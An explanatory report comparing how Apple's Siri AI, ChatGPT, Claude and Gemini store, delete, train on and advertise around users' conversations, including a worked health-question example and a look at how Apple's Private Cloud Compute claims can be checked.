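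The sceptics do have a fair complaint about how Apple presents the choice. On its product page, Apple promises the most helpful assistant as well as the most trusted, as though privacy involved no trade-off. If a privacy rule makes Siri worse at a particular task, Apple could name the task and let customers decide whether they mind.

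## What the deletion setting removes and what Apple still stores

The Keep Conversations setting is under Siri in the iPhone's Settings app. If a user chooses 30 days or one year, the phone deletes each conversation in the Siri app once it is older than that, according to Tom's Guide. Engadget directs readers who want to erase their history to this setting, but someone who switches to 30 days today still has the past month's chats.

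She has to delete those chats by hand. *Apple Keeps Your Siri AI Conversations*, Adorno's (2026) guide for the technology site BGR, describes swiping left on a single chat, or using Select in the app's menu to remove several at once. It also recommends locking the app with Face ID or Touch ID, so that somebody who picks up her unlocked phone can still ask Siri a question but can't open her old conversations. Without the lock, that person could read any chats the retention period hadn't yet removed.

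The default was "Forever" in the developer beta and very probably still is in the public release, though the evidence is indirect. Adorno's guide, published on 2 November, seven weeks after the release, lists the three options without saying which is the default. But he treats deletion as something the user has to do, which would make little sense if chats expired by default. Apple's privacy notice of 26 October doesn't mention Keep Conversations.

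The app's history leaves out short commands such as "play a song", but Apple may still store the text of some of them. In its notice, Apple gives playing an album as an example of a search request, and it stores the text of search requests by default.

### Criticism of keeping chats forever

The how-to editor at Tom's Guide opened the Siri app during testing and found her late-night questions and half-finished drafts saved in order and copied to her other devices. She objects that Apple has turned Siri, which used to just answer questions, into a permanent diary. Her main example of what it accumulates is health symptoms, and she sees no reason to accept the risk of storing them when a setting can remove it.

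She is right about the accumulation. Three years of health questions reveal far more than one month of them, including when a problem began and whether it got worse. She describes the record as "sitting in the cloud", but if Apple's end-to-end encryption works, the likelier threats are people who can get into the user's devices, such as a partner who knows the passcode or a child who borrows an iPad signed in to the same account.

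The old Siri also kept more than she suggests. According to Apple's notice, the device stores a history of Siri requests, and Apple stores data about them, whether or not the user has turned on Siri AI. She can now scroll through the conversations, which is the new part.

There is a reasonable case for Apple's default of keeping everything, because users can change their minds later but can't recover a useful conversation deleted after 30 days. Still, Apple could have avoided the problem by asking users how long to keep their chats. It already shows them a screen about sharing data when they turn on Siri AI, and it could have offered the three retention periods on the next screen.

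### The other records of a request

Keep Conversations applies only to the history in the Siri app. Apple's notices describe several other records of the same request, with different rules.

Apple says the device stores a history of requests to Siri and Dictation, the feature that types what the user says, and may use it to personalise Siri. Apple doesn't say whether this is the same history that the Siri app keeps. If the two are separate, Siri could keep using a question after the app deletes the chat.

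Two separate stores seem more likely, because people who declined Siri AI also have the on-device history, and Apple gives different instructions for deleting it. Users have to turn off Siri. Apple says in one passage that this is enough to delete the transcripts, but in another that users must also turn off Dictation. This is a clumsy way to erase one question, though users can presumably turn Siri back on afterwards.

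When Siri needs information from the web, Apple may also receive and store all or part of the request as a search query, according to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, a companion notice with the same date. The query may arrive with the user's location, her topics of interest and the apps she uses. Apple uses queries to improve its search results. It also sends a small random sample to unnamed "search tools" to check the quality of its own.

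Apple stores these queries unless the user turns off Help Apple Improve Search, in the Search section of Settings. In *What happens on your device, stays on your device*, a software developer complained that in an earlier version of macOS the same option was on by default and hidden at the very bottom of a settings page. Even with the option off, Apple still stores the user's Siri searches if she has separately agreed to help improve Siri, until she withdraws that agreement in a different part of Settings.

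This storage is easy to overlook because Apple says Private Cloud Compute keeps no user data. Apple's search service can keep the query it receives for a question even if the servers that answer the question keep nothing. Federighi's assurance that requests are "never stored" can only apply to Private Cloud Compute.

Apple has a method for looking things up without learning the query, which it calls Private Information Retrieval. The phone and the server follow a cryptographic procedure that returns the right database entry without revealing to the server which one the phone wanted. Apple uses it to suggest emoji and, in some cases, to identify what the camera is pointing at. It doesn't describe using it for ordinary web questions, perhaps because the method needs a database that Apple hosts, and the web is too large and changes too quickly for that.

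Apple also keeps what it calls request data. Its examples are the category of the request, whether Siri completed it, details of the device and its performance, and approximate location if Siri has permission to use it. The examples don't include the words of the request. Apple may keep this data for up to two years. Users can withhold their location, but the only way the notice gives to stop the rest is to not use Siri.

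Siri also uses what Apple calls contextual data to understand names. This data can include the names and nicknames of contacts, family relationships, the labels on people in photos, and the names of installed apps. A list of apps can be revealing by itself if one of them is for tracking fertility or quitting gambling. Apple says it uses this data only to check whether Siri understood a request and to help devices understand their user better. It doesn't say how long it keeps the data.

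People who agree to help improve Siri give Apple much more. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* lists the audio and text of what they say, Siri's replies and the links they open from web searches. Apple's main notice also lists their conversation history from the Siri app. Apple may keep the shared data for up to two years, and the small part that its graders have reviewed for longer, with no end date. Graders check whether Siri answered well, and they may see the names of the user's contacts or apps if these are relevant to the request.

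This agreement largely undoes the privacy from Apple that the encryption provides. Apple still can't read the synced history, but the user has given it a readable second copy.

### A health question on 1 October

Suppose a woman has set Keep Conversations to 30 days. On 1 October 2026 she asks Siri whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and Siri searches the web before answering. Her other settings are Apple's defaults, so Help Apple Improve Search is on. She has not agreed to share data for improving Siri, but the table also shows what would happen if she had.

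| Record | What it contains | On 31 October 2026 | Latest date under Apple's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri app conversation, on her devices and in iCloud | Her question and Siri's answer | Gone | 31 October 2026 |
| Request on Private Cloud Compute | Her question and anything needed to answer it | Gone, according to Apple | When Siri has answered |
| On-device history | Transcript of her question | Unclear | None given; she can delete it by turning off Siri |
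| Stored search query | All or part of her question | Unclear | None given |
| Request data | Category, success, device, perhaps approximate location | May remain | October 2028 |
| Contextual data | Names of contacts, apps and so on | Unclear | None given |
| Shared data, if she had opted in | Audio, text, Siri's answer, Siri app conversation | May remain | October 2028 |
| Shared data that a grader has reviewed | The same, for a small sample | May remain | None given |

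The first row assumes that she doesn't return to the conversation. If she asks a follow-up question in the same chat on 12 October, the 30 days might start from that date, but neither Apple's notices nor the published guides explain how the app counts the days.

The stored search query is the most troubling row because it can contain the words of her question and has no stated time limit. The two-year limit might apply, since Apple describes request data as part of the user's "request history" and may count search queries in that history too. But the limit appears in a passage about categories and device details, and *Search & Privacy* doesn't repeat it. Apple could add a sentence clarifying whether the limit covers search queries.

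Her 30-day setting deleted the conversation from the Siri app as promised, removing the copy that people around her could have read. It didn't reduce what Apple knows, because Apple says it couldn't read that conversation anyway. The real use of automatic deletion is to protect chats from people who can get at the phone, though much of the May coverage presented it as a contrast with companies that collect their users' chats.

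Apple would not have stored her query if she had turned off Help Apple Improve Search before asking. If she turns it off now, Apple will stop storing new queries, but Apple doesn't say whether it deletes those it already has.

An optional log called the Apple Intelligence Report can show users part of what left their phones. Apple says the log lists requests sent to Private Cloud Compute and to extensions such as ChatGPT, but does not say that it lists search queries.

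### If the question goes to ChatGPT

Siri can also pass a question to ChatGPT, but only if the user has set up the ChatGPT extension, which is off by default. Siri then sends a request when the user asks for ChatGPT by name, or offers to send one when ChatGPT might have a useful answer. According to Apple's December 2025 notice *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, the user can turn off the confirmation step. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes much the same arrangement.

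OpenAI receives the question and any attached file or photo, along with details such as the device type, language, time zone and country. Apple hides the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, but passes on a general location.

Apple's terms bar OpenAI from training on the question and its answer, and from storing them unless the law requires it, but only if the user hasn't linked a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* confirms these terms, though OpenAI wrote that page for iOS 18, the version from two years ago.

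If she has linked an account, OpenAI saves the exchange in her ChatGPT history and may use it for training, depending on her settings there. Her question about ibuprofen is then visible to her in both the Siri app and ChatGPT. The 30-day limit removes the Siri copy on 31 October. Nothing in either company's documents suggests that it also removes the ChatGPT copy, so she would have to delete that herself.

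This makes the unlinked extension unusually private in one respect. OpenAI has to discard the words of a question once it has answered, while Apple may keep the same words for an unstated period if Siri answers through a web search. In both cases, Apple still keeps its own request data, along with the recording and transcript if the user has agreed to help improve Siri.

Adorno (2026), in *5 Essential Siri AI Privacy Settings You Need To Change*, advises turning the extension off, since Siri AI can now answer most of what people once needed ChatGPT for. This is sensible for someone who has forgotten they linked an account. But he also writes that the linked version would share everything the user asked Siri, while Apple says that only the requests Siri passes to ChatGPT reach OpenAI.

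### The new request to train on conversations

On 14 September, the day of the public release, Apple began asking people who turned on Siri AI for permission to train on what they say to it. The screen is titled "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence" and has two buttons, "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now" (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). Apple had long asked a similar question about Siri and Dictation, but it now also wants the data for its foundation models, the large, general models that Siri AI and Apple's other AI features run on.

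AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) appeared the same day. In it, Amber Neely argued that Apple had reversed its position after assuring customers that it could make Siri AI work well without their data. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes her article alongside Miller's more relaxed view that Apple collects the same types of data as before from customers who agree, and has only added a use for the data.

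Apple's earlier statements support Neely. In a description of its training data dated 1 January, Apple (2026) wrote that it did not use "our users' private personal data or user interactions" to train foundation models. Apple repeated the sentence in the blog post that introduced the models behind Siri AI and on a support page about the program that collects web pages for training. Apple made no exception in any of the three for people who gave permission.

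According to *Siri AI und KI-Training*, an article on the German site MacTechNews, the blog post kept its unconditional promise until the end of August. Apple then added that it would use such data if people explicitly chose to help improve the models. Anyone who read the post over the summer saw a stronger promise than the one in place when Apple released the new Siri.

"Reversed" is still too strong, because someone who taps "Not Now" has the same protection from foundation model training that everyone had in June. Apple made an absolute promise conditional and asked users before acting on the change. Its mistake was either making the absolute promise or dropping it so quietly.

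The same permission now covers much more sensitive material than it used to, so Miller's point that the data hasn't changed is right only about the types of data. People who agreed in previous years were mostly sharing dictated messages and requests for timers and songs. People who agree now may be sharing long conversations about their health or marriage, including what they typed into the Siri app.

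The screen's design also drew criticism. MacTechNews reports that the consent button is blue and prominent, while the decline button is grey and sits below it. "Not Now" also implies that Apple will ask again, and there is no button for a plain no. MacTechNews still thinks Apple compares well with AI companies that store every conversation and mention it in the small print.

Neely also asked who the "review personnel" in Apple's terms were. Apple partly answers this in its notice of 26 October, which allows only Apple employees to listen to audio. Apple doesn't make the same promise about written transcripts, and it says that outside service providers may process and store the data, so contractors could be reading text. The notice describes the older programme, Improve Siri and Dictation, but Apple's main notice directs people to it for information about both programmes.

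Users who agreed to share data can withdraw permission later in the Privacy & Security settings, under Analytics & Improvements, according to AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data*. Withdrawing stops future sharing but doesn't undo past training, and Apple doesn't promise in its notices to delete the copies it has stored.

The new screen is also some evidence that privacy rules held Siri back. Just before launch, Apple weakened a promise it was using in its marketing, which suggests its engineers expected real conversations to improve the models in ways that synthetic and licensed data could not. It is only mild evidence about the earlier delays, though, because Apple built and released Siri AI before it had collected anything through the new screen.

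### Whether Apple trains on user data by default

According to Apple's notices, the company may "fine-tune" several models with data from people who have agreed only to use the product. Fine-tuning is a form of training in which a company adjusts a working model with further examples. The notices therefore don't support Adorno's claim that Apple, unlike other chatbot makers, trains its models on people's data only if they specifically permit it.

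Search is the clearest case. In *Search & Privacy*, Apple says it may use search queries, including questions put to Siri, to fine-tune its search models. This is on by default, but users can turn it off. Apple may have used the woman's question about ibuprofen to train a model without showing her a request for permission. Apple says people consent to these uses by using Search, but few users would call that specific permission.

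Apple says in its main notice that it may use request data to fine-tune models, including those for Siri, Voice Control, translation and speech recognition. This also applies to people who never opted in. Request data seems to consist of categories and outcomes rather than what people said, so using it for fine-tuning may not count as training on conversations. For example, a record that Siri failed at a certain kind of task could help Apple improve Siri without revealing anyone's words.

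Apple's claim was narrower than Adorno's because it covered only foundation models. It is true if the models that Apple fine-tunes by default are different ones, which they probably are. Voice Control and speech recognition existed long before Siri AI, and Apple's wording seems to describe smaller, single-purpose models. But Siri AI runs on foundation models, and Apple doesn't explain which "Siri" models it means. If they include the foundation models, Apple's promise to people who tapped "Not Now" would be false.

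Apple can fairly say that it asks before using conversations to train the large models behind Siri AI, but not that all its training on what people type is opt-in. Commentators who credit Apple with that broader promise are claiming more than its own legal terms do.

### Whether it matters that the data has no name on it

Apple addresses worries about stored data in the first sentence of its Siri notice, which says that Siri data is not associated with the user's Apple Account. Apple instead uses a random identifier that changes several times an hour. If this works as described, questions a customer asks on different days should look as if they came from different people, so Apple cannot look up everything she has asked, and neither can a hacker or a court that goes to Apple with her name.

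This is a substantial protection. A company that stores chats under a customer's account can combine her medical worries, debts and travel plans into one profile, and Apple's method is meant to prevent that. It also makes the missing time limit on search queries less serious, because an old query about ibuprofen and blood pressure, separated from everything else, could have come from many people.

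Changing the identifier works less well when the question itself identifies the person, because the words stay the same. Someone might ask about a rare disease and a particular clinic in a small town, or search for her own name. Questions asked within a few minutes of each other can also share an identifier, so one about a symptom may be linked to one about the bus home. For people who agree to share their conversations, Apple says it takes steps to remove personal details, but it doesn't describe the steps or how often they fail.

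Apple's privacy case is weaker still for contextual data, which can include the names of a user's contacts and of people in her photos. Apple says this data also has a random identifier, but doesn't repeat there that the identifier is replaced several times an hour. That may be a drafting oversight, but if it isn't, the most identifying records would also be the easiest to link to one another.

Separating the data from the account also makes it harder to delete. If Apple really cannot tell which stored queries came from the woman in the example, it presumably cannot find them to erase them at her request. She can delete the conversation in the Siri app at any time, but she has to wait for Apple to discard the stored queries, and Apple has not said when it will.

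## How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle history, training and advertising

Google offers temporary chats in Gemini, but it also deletes ordinary chats automatically by default, which was easy to miss in the May coverage of Apple's rivals. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini deletes a user's activity after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion.

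Google's default for deleting chats is stricter than Apple's. Unless the user changes the setting, Gemini deletes chats after 18 months, while the Siri app will very probably keep them forever. Apple does offer a shorter minimum, 30 days against Google's three months. Someone who wants every medical question deleted within a month can set that once in the Siri app, but in Gemini she would have to keep deleting chats by hand or remember to start temporary ones.

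Google's setting is on the Activity page of Gemini's website, where people can also delete everything from the last hour or the last day.

The 18-month period has exceptions, and as with the Siri app, deleting the visible conversation doesn't delete everything connected with it. Human reviewers read some chats to improve Google's services, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Google says it disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It also keeps some records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until that person deletes their Google Account. If Gemini calls on another Google service, such as YouTube or Wallet, that service may store its own record.

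### Deleting chats in ChatGPT and Claude

The May contrast is more accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Google. ChatGPT saves chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A business or university can set a retention period for the accounts it manages, but OpenAI describes no such option for personal accounts. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes only manual deletion. Otherwise, Anthropic keeps personal data for as long as "reasonably necessary", which is too vague for a user to check.

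Cult of Mac's *Apple’s AI-powered Siri may forget your chats by design* wrongly claimed that ChatGPT "does not even provide an option to delete individual chats". Users can delete a chat by pointing at it in the sidebar, clicking the three dots beside its title, selecting Delete and confirming, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. The same menu has an Archive command, which hides a chat without deleting it. Cult of Mac may have meant automatic deletion, which ChatGPT lacks.

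When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic remove it from view immediately and from their servers within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI may keep a chat longer if it has already separated the chat from the user's account or needs it for security or legal reasons. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven years. A user who rates an answer with a thumbs up or down also gives Anthropic permission to store the related data for five years.

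Files can also outlast the chat. If a ChatGPT user uploads a scan of her blood test and ChatGPT saves it to her file library, deleting the conversation does not delete the scan.

Temporary chats don't disappear from OpenAI's servers at once. The company can hold on to them for as long as 30 days as a safety measure, the same limit that normally applies to a chat the user saved and then deleted. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. Anthropic calls its version an incognito chat and gives no storage period for it on its retention page.

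If the woman who asked Siri about ibuprofen on 1 October 2026 had instead asked the other three assistants with their default settings, ChatGPT would keep the conversation until she deleted it, and Claude probably would too. Gemini would delete it around 1 April 2028. If she had deleted all three chats that evening, OpenAI and Anthropic would normally have erased their copies by the end of October. Google says it starts deletion immediately but gives no deadline in its instructions. If she had used temporary chats, Google's copy would have expired on 4 October and OpenAI's by 31 October.

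### Training and how to refuse it

Gurman expected Apple to argue in its marketing that rivals train on what users say, which is true of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI may use prompts, answers, files and images from ChatGPT to improve its models unless the user opts out. Google trains on chats while its "Keep activity" setting is on, which is the default for adults.

Opting out of training is much easier in ChatGPT than in Gemini. ChatGPT users can turn off training under Data controls in the settings and still keep their chat history. In Gemini, the Keep activity setting controls both, so users have to give up saved history to stop Google from training on their chats. They also lose Gemini's connections to Gmail, Google Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos and YouTube. Users who want Gemini to search their email, as Siri AI can, have to leave Keep activity on.

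Turning off Keep activity doesn't stop every use of her chats either. Google says its Gemini settings don't control whether it anonymises chats to improve its services. If she sends feedback, Google may also collect the last 24 hours of her chats, and may keep what its reviewers have read for three years.

Neither product uses temporary chats for training. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that these chats can still draw on what ChatGPT remembers about the user, unless she chooses the unpersonalised version before her first message. If she later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and her usual training setting applies.

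Anthropic is harder to classify. In August 2025 it began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. This resembles Apple's request for permission, except that the switch in Anthropic's pop-up was already set to allow training, so anyone who clicked the main button without reading the rest had agreed. Apple's screen also steers people towards sharing, but its button is at least labelled with what it does.

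If a Claude user agrees, Anthropic may keep her chats in its training systems for up to five years, after removing details that identify her. If she later changes her mind, Anthropic stops using her old and new chats for future training. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of future training. Neither step affects models Anthropic has already trained or training already under way.

In an October 2025 version of its training policy, Anthropic excluded raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied it into the conversation, which helps protect other people's information. Google's notice has no such exclusion and says that Gemini may use information from connected apps to improve the service. If Gemini reads an email from a user's friend, Google could therefore train on it even though the friend has never used Gemini or agreed to anything.

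Google is more careful with sound and video. It doesn't use recordings from Gemini Live, its spoken conversation mode, to improve its services unless the user opts in, which is close to Apple's rule for Siri recordings. But by default Google trains on the transcripts, which contain the sensitive part of most questions.

Apple has an advantage over OpenAI and Google because it asks before training its large models on conversations. The advantage is less clear because Apple also fine-tunes its search models on people's queries by default.

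### Who can read the stored chats

OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read chats for four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support or fixing problems, handling legal matters, and improving models if the user hasn't opted out. It says it logs every access. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones to train the models. Turning off Keep activity stops this review, though reviewers may still see chats when Google investigates abuse or threats to safety.

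Both companies warn people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The warning is honest but hard to follow for someone who wants help with a rash or a divorce, because the question itself contains the sensitive information.

Anthropic doesn't explain on its retention page when staff may read a chat. It scans chats for breaches of its rules and trains on them with users' permission, so it must store them in a form its systems can read. None of the three companies describes protection like the end-to-end encryption on the Siri app's synced history. This is a bigger difference between Apple and its rivals than any difference in retention periods.

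Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep readable logs. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) has kept all prompts to its most capable models, and their responses, for 30 days on every platform that offers them, to support its safety work. This changed nothing for Claude's consumer plans, where Anthropic already stored chats. A company with logs can work out how someone misused a model over several days. If Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing, as Apple says, Apple can't do that with the requests it handles there. Apple doesn't mention this drawback, though it probably matters less for Siri AI than for the models Anthropic is worried about.

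The table gives the rules for personal accounts. The date at the top of each column applies unless an entry gives another.

| | ChatGPT (November 2026) | Claude (July 2026) | Gemini (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default retention | Until the user deletes the chat | No fixed period | 18 months |
| Automatic deletion | None for personal accounts | None described | After 3, 18 or 36 months, or never |
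| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, except for security or legal reasons or if already separated from the account | Gone within 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Removal starts at once, no deadline given; up to 3 years if a reviewer read the chat |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No period given | 72 hours |
| Training by default | Yes (2026) | The user decides; the switch was preset to allow it (August 2025) | Yes for adults (undated help page), but not on audio or Live video |
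| How to refuse training | Data controls in the settings (2026) | Privacy settings | Turn off Keep activity, or use temporary chats |
| Can the company read stored chats? | Yes, for four stated purposes (2026) | Yes, judging by its scanning and training | Yes; reviewers read some of them |

Federighi complained that most AI providers keep conversations by default, and all three do. His suggestion that users have to do all the work themselves is less accurate, since Google's timer runs automatically.

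### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court order can override any of these deletion periods, as one did for OpenAI. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats could contain evidence, for instance of people using ChatGPT to read articles without paying. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

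The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most developers who paid to use OpenAI's models in their own products. It left out the Enterprise and Edu plans, and developers with special agreements under which OpenAI stored nothing.

Many users learned only in June that OpenAI had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. VentureBeat reported that the company had confirmed this, and one angry post about it on X drew more than a million views. The software engineer Simon Willison thought paying developers might well move to companies whose retention policies "aren't subverted by this court order".

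OpenAI said the order didn't change anyone's training settings and that it was storing the preserved chats separately, where only a small legal and security team could reach them. If so, the practical harm to most people was small. But users had deleted chats, or started temporary ones, on the understanding that OpenAI would erase them within 30 days, and for more than four months it didn't.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the two sides that the court approved in October. OpenAI returned to its usual 30-day retention period but still had to keep the chats it had already preserved.

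In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a different set of conversations: 20 million ChatGPT logs from people who had no part in the lawsuit, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the logs had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so it didn't include the chats that people had tried to delete in 2025.

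Removing names may not have protected every user, because a program that strips identifying details from 20 million conversations will probably miss some.

A timer like Google's would not have helped against the preservation order, because the judge had told OpenAI to keep whatever it would normally delete. Google or Anthropic could face the same kind of order if sued. This risk is the best argument for Apple's approach. A judge could tell Apple to keep the encrypted copies of Siri conversations, but if the encryption works, Apple couldn't read them or give anyone else a readable version. To get one, the court would have to go to the user and her phone.

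The argument doesn't apply to the search queries that Apple stores in readable form. Apple says it doesn't link them to anyone's account, but the publishers in the OpenAI case wanted a large sample of what people had typed and didn't need names. Apple could presumably supply such a sample.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. They appear for adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on Plus or Pro. OpenAI places the ads below ChatGPT's answers, labels them as sponsored and says they don't influence the answers. In October it confirmed that it was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply, according to Schoon (2026) in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*.

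In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI says it chooses ads based on what the user is asking about and seems to want, the text of the ad, the page it links to, and the advertiser's hints about where it would fit. If ad personalisation is on, OpenAI also uses her wider ChatGPT activity, which can include past chats and what the assistant remembers about her.

OpenAI lets users turn off personalisation and clear the data it uses for ads, but they will still see ads based on the current chat. To avoid ads altogether, users can pay for Plus or Pro, or stay on the Free plan and accept fewer messages a day, an option OpenAI described when it announced its ad test.

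OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which OpenAI asks for permission before personalising ads, and this may be how it is introducing ads in Europe. Until the user agrees, the ads depend on their current question, rough location and device. In the site's example, a person asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad beside the answer.

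OpenAI says it doesn't sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. But a company that aims an ad at people asking about debt can guess what anyone who clicks it was discussing. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, which should have spared the woman with the ibuprofen question. It is less clear whether that exclusion covers someone who wants a new mattress because her back hurts.

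### Google's changing position on Gemini

Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show people ads, according to its privacy pages of 26 October 2026. That looks increasingly likely to change, and Google promises to tell users clearly if it does.

In December 2025 the trade magazine AdWeek reported that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini during 2026. Dan Taylor, a Google vice-president for advertising, replied that the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that" (9to5Google, *Google says there are ‘no plans’ to put ads in the Gemini*, 2025). Four months later Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that the company was "open-minded" about ads in Gemini (PhoneArena, 2026). He suggested that ad formats that worked in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search, could move to Gemini.

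By the end of November, Google was seeking an engineering director to "bring advertising to the Gemini app", according to a job listing quoted in *Google Ads Are Coming To Gemini* (Schwartz, 2026). The director would plan the system over several years, including how it detects what a user wants, runs auctions between advertisers and generates ads. In the listing, Google also asks for privacy protections and for ads that users can tell apart from answers.

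The job listing offers up to $427,000 a year, plus bonus and shares, which suggests that the company plans to need the role, but it doesn't confirm a launch. Schwartz quotes Barron's as saying that investors might have to wait years for the benefits.

In *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, Dosi (2026) credits the discovery to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation, and says Google has no launch date. According to Dosi, the Bureau also found that people's chat history would help determine which ads they saw. The passages Schwartz quotes don't mention chat history. They mention detecting intent, which Google could do from the current conversation alone.

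Google's present promise covers Gemini chats, but when Gemini passes information to another Google service, Google's general privacy policy applies, and that policy allows personalised advertising. A question that Gemini sends to another service might therefore affect someone's ads indirectly. Google could clarify this with a sentence in its Gemini notice.

None of this should apply to Siri AI if, as Apple says, Google never receives Siri's requests. Still, Jungco (2026), in *Apple’s Siri Revamp May Add Auto-Deleting Chats*, wrote in May that highlighting the partnership with Google could complicate Apple's privacy message, given Google's long history in advertising.

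### Has Apple promised a Siri without ads?

Apple hasn't made that promise in its June announcement, its January 2025 privacy statement or its October privacy notice. The idea comes from predictions about Apple's marketing in Thurrott's and heise's summaries of Gurman's newsletter.

Apple's promises not to use Siri data for marketing profiles or sell it are valuable, but a company can make similar promises and still show ads. OpenAI, which shows ads in ChatGPT, also says it doesn't sell users' data or give their conversations to advertisers.

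Apple already sells ads in the App Store, Apple News and its Stocks app, and in the App Store it can match them to a person's current search. It could do the same in Siri, by showing an ad for a mattress shop to someone who asks about mattresses, without building a profile of that person. Apple says it has never made Siri data available for advertising, but that statement is about the past and wouldn't obviously prevent this.

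There is no sign that Apple plans to put ads in the Siri app. Guides to the app don't describe any, and Apple needs the money less than OpenAI, which says that ads help pay for its free service. Putting an ad under a medical question could also damage Apple's reputation for privacy, even if Apple chose the ad on the phone and told the advertiser nothing.

In February 2026, shortly before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no advertisers influencing the answers. It added that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Apple has yet to make a similar promise about what Siri users will see.

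## Whether Apple's server claims can be checked

A user who deletes a chat in ChatGPT or Gemini has to trust the company to erase its copy. Apple says Private Cloud Compute is different because outside researchers can inspect the software that handles users' requests. Those requests may include text from a user's emails and messages.

### How a request reaches the server

Apple can protect stored Siri conversations with end-to-end encryption because its servers only have to hold them. A server that answers a question has to read it, unless it computes on encrypted data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes the techniques for doing that as expensive and esoteric. Apple's design therefore lets the server read a request, but Apple says in *Private Cloud Compute*, its original account of the system, that the server cannot keep it.

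Suppose Siri needs a server to answer the woman's question about ibuprofen. Her phone first sends a request to a program that spreads work among the available machines, and the program returns a short list of them. The request specifies which model the phone needs but doesn't identify her, so an attacker who has taken over one server would struggle to steer a particular person's questions to that server.

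The phone then checks the servers on the list. Each has a certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware. Each also provides an attestation, a signed statement of the software it is running. The attestation contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software, and any change to the software changes the code. Apple publishes the fingerprints of approved versions in a public log, and outsiders could tell if Apple later removed one. The phone won't send the question to a server whose fingerprint isn't in the log.

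Next, the phone encrypts the question so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. The phone sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple and cannot read the question. A single-use token proves that the device is allowed to use the service, but the token does not reveal whose device it is.

One of the servers decrypts the question, answers it and deletes it. In case deletion fails, the server encrypts its storage with a random key that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so a restart makes any leftover data unreadable. Apple left out the remote login tools that engineers normally use to repair servers, and only log entries of types it defined in advance can leave the machine. In a notice of 14 September, Apple says it may collect the approximate size of a request and its answer, the features involved and the time taken, but none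 of the content.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the server software, part of its human-readable source code, and tools for running a slightly modified version of the software on a Mac. It also pays people who find serious flaws. Outsiders can check some of Apple's claims much better than others.

| Apple's claim | What an outsider can do | What still requires trust |
|---|---|---|
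| Phones send requests only to servers running listed software | Take apart the phone's software and watch it work | That later updates keep the check |
| Servers run the software they report | Compare attestations with the public log | The chips that sign the attestations |
| The software deletes each request | Study the published software and run it on a Mac | That researchers haven't missed anything |
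| Apple cannot link a request to a person | Study the tokens and other data the phone sends | That Apple and the relay company don't share IP addresses |
| Nobody has tampered with the servers | Very little | Apple's inspections, which an outside observer monitors |

Florian Schaub, who studies usable privacy at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code. He still welcomed Apple's openness to researchers and regulators because it "at least facilitates external validation" of the company's claims. That seems right, but iPhone owners benefit only if someone checks those claims and Apple fixes any problems they find.

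Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested some of these claims in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They were the first to reverse-engineer the part of the system that runs on Apple's devices, using iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5, and they confirmed that the devices use the procedure Apple describes. They also found that the servers' answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with the servers keeping nothing, but a server could also store requests without using them in its answers.

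Some details didn't match Apple's documents. Tokens meant to be used once worked between two and five times. Each token also contained a value that could be used to link requests from the same device, although only the server processing a request receives everything needed to do so. The researchers don't report any way to read another person's requests.

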